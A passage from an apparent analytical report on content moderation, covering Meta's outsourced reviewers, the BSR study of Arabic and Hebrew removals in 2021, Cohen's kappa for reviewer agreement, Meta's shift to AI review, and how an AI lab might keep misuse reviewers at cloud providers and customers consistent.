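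Barrett recommends that platforms end outsourcing and employ moderators directly. His best evidence comes from Valera Zaicev, who reviewed posts from the former Soviet republics in two Dublin buildings. In Facebook's own building, Zaicev handled 60 to 80 items a day and could consult Facebook's regional experts. After he moved to the contractor's building, the target rose to 350 items, and the supervisors there did not know the region's slurs or terrorist groups. This is one person's account, but it compares the same reviewer doing the same kind of work. Zaicev worked for the contractor in both buildings, so the difference came from workload and access to experts. A company can write requirements for both into a contract without hiring anyone.

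Facebook defended outsourcing as a way to find speakers of dozens of languages, cover every time zone and move people quickly to a crisis. But in 2020 its moderators understood only about 50 languages, while the platform supported more than 100. They used translation software for the others.

### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

In May 2021, fighting between Israel and Hamas and protests in Jerusalem tested this system in two languages at once. Palestinians complained that Meta was removing their posts. Meta's Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews some of the company's decisions, called for an independent investigation. Meta commissioned one from BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on human rights, and BSR published its findings in 2022.

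BSR concluded that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content, relative to the number of speakers in the area, and had missed more violations in Hebrew. It found no evidence that anyone at Meta intended this. The two languages had different safeguards:

| | Arabic | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for hostile speech | Yes, but probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic | None |
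| Reviewers | Too few, and some may not have understood the dialect | Too few, after Meta and its contractors lost Hebrew speakers in the preceding weeks |
| Where Meta did worse | Wrongful removals | Missed violations |

Meta trained its Arabic classifiers on reviewers' decisions, so if reviewers misunderstood a Palestinian expression, the classifiers probably learned the same mistake. A lab that trains a misuse classifier on decisions by a cloud provider's staff could spread their errors to every other distribution route.

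An outsourced worker mistakenly added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags while copying names from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. The mistake affected everyone who searched for the hashtag, which people were using to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, days after Israeli police had entered it. BSR recommended that Meta's own employees approve such additions. That is a sensible rule for any change that applies to all users at once, because the contractor's staff may not be able to see the consequences.

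BSR could not measure the size of the bias because nobody knew how many posts in each language actually broke the rules. Arabic posts might also have broken the rules more often, partly because Hamas governed Gaza and Meta banned praise of it. BSR therefore relied on individual mistakes, internal data and interviews. Meta agreed to carry out 10 of BSR's 21 recommendations fully and 4 partly, was still assessing 6, and rejected 1 (Sissons, 2022, *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta's Human Rights Impact*).

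### Why 94% agreement can be a poor result

Without a known right answer, a company can give the same cases to two teams and see how often they agree. Suppose a lab's reviewers and a cloud provider's reviewers each judge 1,000 flagged conversations:

| | Cloud: violation | Cloud: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lab: violation** | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| **Lab: no violation** | 30 | 880 | 910 |
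| **Total** | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

The teams agree on 60 + 880 = 940 of the 1,000 conversations, or 94%. But most of this agreement concerns conversations in which neither team saw a violation. At least one team saw a violation in 120 conversations, and both did in only 60 of those. A cloud team that marked every conversation as harmless would still agree with the lab on 910 conversations, or 91%.

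Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for the agreement that two teams would reach by chance. Each team here finds violations in 9% of conversations. If they made their decisions independently, both would say "violation" in 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81% of cases and both would say "no violation" in 0.91 × 0.91 = 82.81%. Chance agreement is therefore 83.62%. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the teams actually cover:

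kappa = (0.94 − 0.8362) ÷ (1 − 0.8362) ≈ 0.63

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The lazy team would score 0 despite its 91% agreement.

A lab still has to interpret kappa carefully, because it depends on how common violations are. If the teams had agreed on 470 violations and 470 harmless conversations and split the other 60 evenly, agreement would again be 94%, but kappa would be 0.88. A lower kappa at one cloud provider may therefore mean only that its customers break the rules less often. The lab can avoid this by giving all its providers the same test cases.

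Kappa also doesn't show which team is more lenient. Suppose the lab's team had marked all 60 disputed conversations as violations and the cloud's team had marked none. Kappa would be about 0.64, almost the same as before, but the cloud's team would find only half as many violations as the lab's. That would be clear policy drift, whereas an even split could come from honest differences over hard cases. The lab should always look at the table as well as the score.

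Two teams can also agree and both be wrong, as Miguel and his auditor might have been about the heroin. Training reviewers can even change the estimates of how common violating content is. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimated share of Instagram views that included nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent rise to better training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples.

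### AI takes over from the contractors

Software already made most of Facebook's removal decisions before Meta began replacing contractors with newer AI. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to publish figures on their moderation. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) counts 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts and comments in the EU in the first half of 2025, of which 19.3 million, or 81%, were automated. The share varied greatly by type of violation:

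| Type of violation | Removals | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% |

People still made most of the decisions about threats and bullying, where the same words can be a joke between friends or a serious threat. Many requests that worry AI labs, such as the Seoul bank's request for attack code, are more like threats than spam because judging them also depends on context.

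Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools use large language models. By June these models had taken over about half of the requests for human review, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Human review could fall by more than 90% for some kinds of content, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), though the article's title omits that limit. Meta says people will still handle the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

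AI review could solve several of the problems that Newton and Barrett described. A company can give one model the same instructions everywhere and update them in a moment, and the model does not get tired or threaten auditors. In Meta's early tests, its new AI systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. But even with the same instructions, a model may perform better in some languages than in others.

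### Languages in which the safeguards are weaker

Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with earlier coverage of around 80 languages. That figure doesn't show how well the systems work in each language. In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that the AI often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and removed posts it should have left alone (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Some human teams had shrunk to half their former size. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people, on average, and found 10% more violations.

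Both sides could be right. Suppose 90% of decisions concern languages in which AI makes 20% fewer mistakes than people did, and the other 10% concern languages in which it makes 50% more. If people had made mistakes at the same rate in every language, the total would change as follows:

0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 1.50 = 0.87

Total mistakes would fall by 13%, the same improvement Meta reports, while users of the smaller languages were treated much worse. The shares in this example are invented, and the employees' accounts are not measurements either. Error rates for each language would show whether users of smaller languages were in fact treated worse.

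APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* warns that the cuts will hurt people in politically unstable countries most, because online abuse there can quickly turn into violence. APC, an advocacy group, bases this warning on past failures, including those at X after Elon Musk dismissed much of its safety staff. It has no data on how Meta's new systems perform in South Asia. But a language with few speakers on a platform barely affects the company's average, so the company could easily overlook a failure in that language.

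Another of Meta's figures is even less informative. The company says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people posted in a quarter. Nearly all of those items were never candidates for removal, so, as in the kappa example, the easy cases keep the error rate low even if Meta often gets the difficult ones wrong. If people posted 200 billion items and Meta wrongly removed 100 million of them, the rate would be only 0.05%.

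The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report how many human moderators they have and how accurate their moderation is for each official language of the member states. These reports would reveal a shortage of Estonian-speaking moderators, but they would not have revealed the problems of May 2021, which involved Arabic and Hebrew, because neither is an official language of any member state.

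AI labs should publish or at least collect the same figures for the languages their customers use, including dialects. Many of their safeguards also depend on models that process text, so these safeguards could have the same weakness. A classifier that misses Korean slang for stolen bank credentials would let some attacks through, and one that misclassifies ordinary Korean security terms would flag honest engineers. If Korean-speaking staff reviewed only flagged conversations, they would find the wrongly flagged engineers but not the missed attacks. They also need to read a random sample of unflagged conversations, where the lab's privacy terms allow it.

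### Keeping reviewers at the lab, the cloud and the customer aligned

Staff at Anthropic, AWS and, under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer may now judge flagged conversations under the same Usage Policy, but they have different information. The bank's team can quickly find out that a manager approved the test, while a reviewer at AWS may have only the prompt. The two could therefore reach different verdicts even if they understood the policy the same way.

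The lab can reduce misunderstandings with one shared reviewer manual that includes rulings on hard cases, like Facebook's Known Questions. It should keep the manual in one place, date every change and remove old versions, so that nobody follows an outdated instruction. Reviewers also need a quick way to ask the lab questions. AWS's staff may not be able to send Anthropic a customer's prompt, but they could describe the problem without quoting it. The lab should then send its answer to every team, or the next reviewer with the same problem will invent a rule, as the team leader at Cognizant did.

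The lab could test the manual by writing 200 fictional conversations and having every team judge them. This would use no customer data and give every team the same information. About half should be violations and half innocent conversations that look similar, because a test full of easy cases would produce misleadingly high agreement, as the 880 harmless conversations did. If the host mixes the test cases into the normal queue, reviewers cannot give them special attention.

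People who speak the language should write the cases, since a translated English prompt will not contain the slang or dialect that confuses reviewers. Each language also needs enough cases to reveal a moderate gap between languages. If a team catches 18 of 20 violations in Korean, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%, so twenty cases would reveal only a very large gap.

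The lab's reviewers should take the test as well. If two of them disagree about a conversation, the lab should rewrite the rule or drop the case from the test, because it can hardly blame AWS for choosing either answer.

Appeals will correct some of the remaining mistakes. The DSA gives social media users in the EU access to independent bodies that review platforms' decisions. The *Transparency Report* (2026) of one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers disputes about Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and three other platforms. An AI customer that loses its access would benefit from a similar outside review, especially if the company that suspended it is also a competitor.

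But customers will appeal only decisions that hurt them. Appeals Centre Europe also accepts disputes about harmful posts that a platform has left up, because other users can see those posts. Hardly anyone outside the customer's company will see a conversation in which an AI model helped with an attack, so no one will appeal if a reviewer wrongly clears it, and somebody has to recheck a random sample of cleared cases.

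BSR also found that when Meta wrongly removed a post, the penalty on the user's account remained unless that user appealed. So if an appeal shows that a reviewer has misunderstood a Korean term, the host should look for other customers who lost access for the same reason and restore their access too.

None of this deals with the conflict of interest when a customer reviews its own traffic. The lab's test cases measure only whether reviewers understand the policy. A bank's security team could score perfectly on them and still dismiss an alert about a senior colleague, or about a profitable project that the lab would forbid. Cognizant's auditors had a milder version of this conflict when they scored their own company's work.

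An outside reviewer could check a sample of the alerts that the customer dismissed. With the lab's approval, the customer could choose a law firm or auditor already allowed to read its confidential files, and the reviewer would report only the number and type of wrong decisions. Suppose the bank dismisses 300 alerts in a year and the reviewer reads 30 of them at random. If 30 of the 300 were wrongly dismissed, the reviewer has about a 96% chance of reading at least one of those. If only 3 were, perhaps to protect one employee, the chance falls to about 27%. A random sample is therefore likely to catch a lenient team but can easily miss a single cover-up. The reviewer should also read every dismissed alert about cyber or biological weapons, where one wrong decision could do the most damage.
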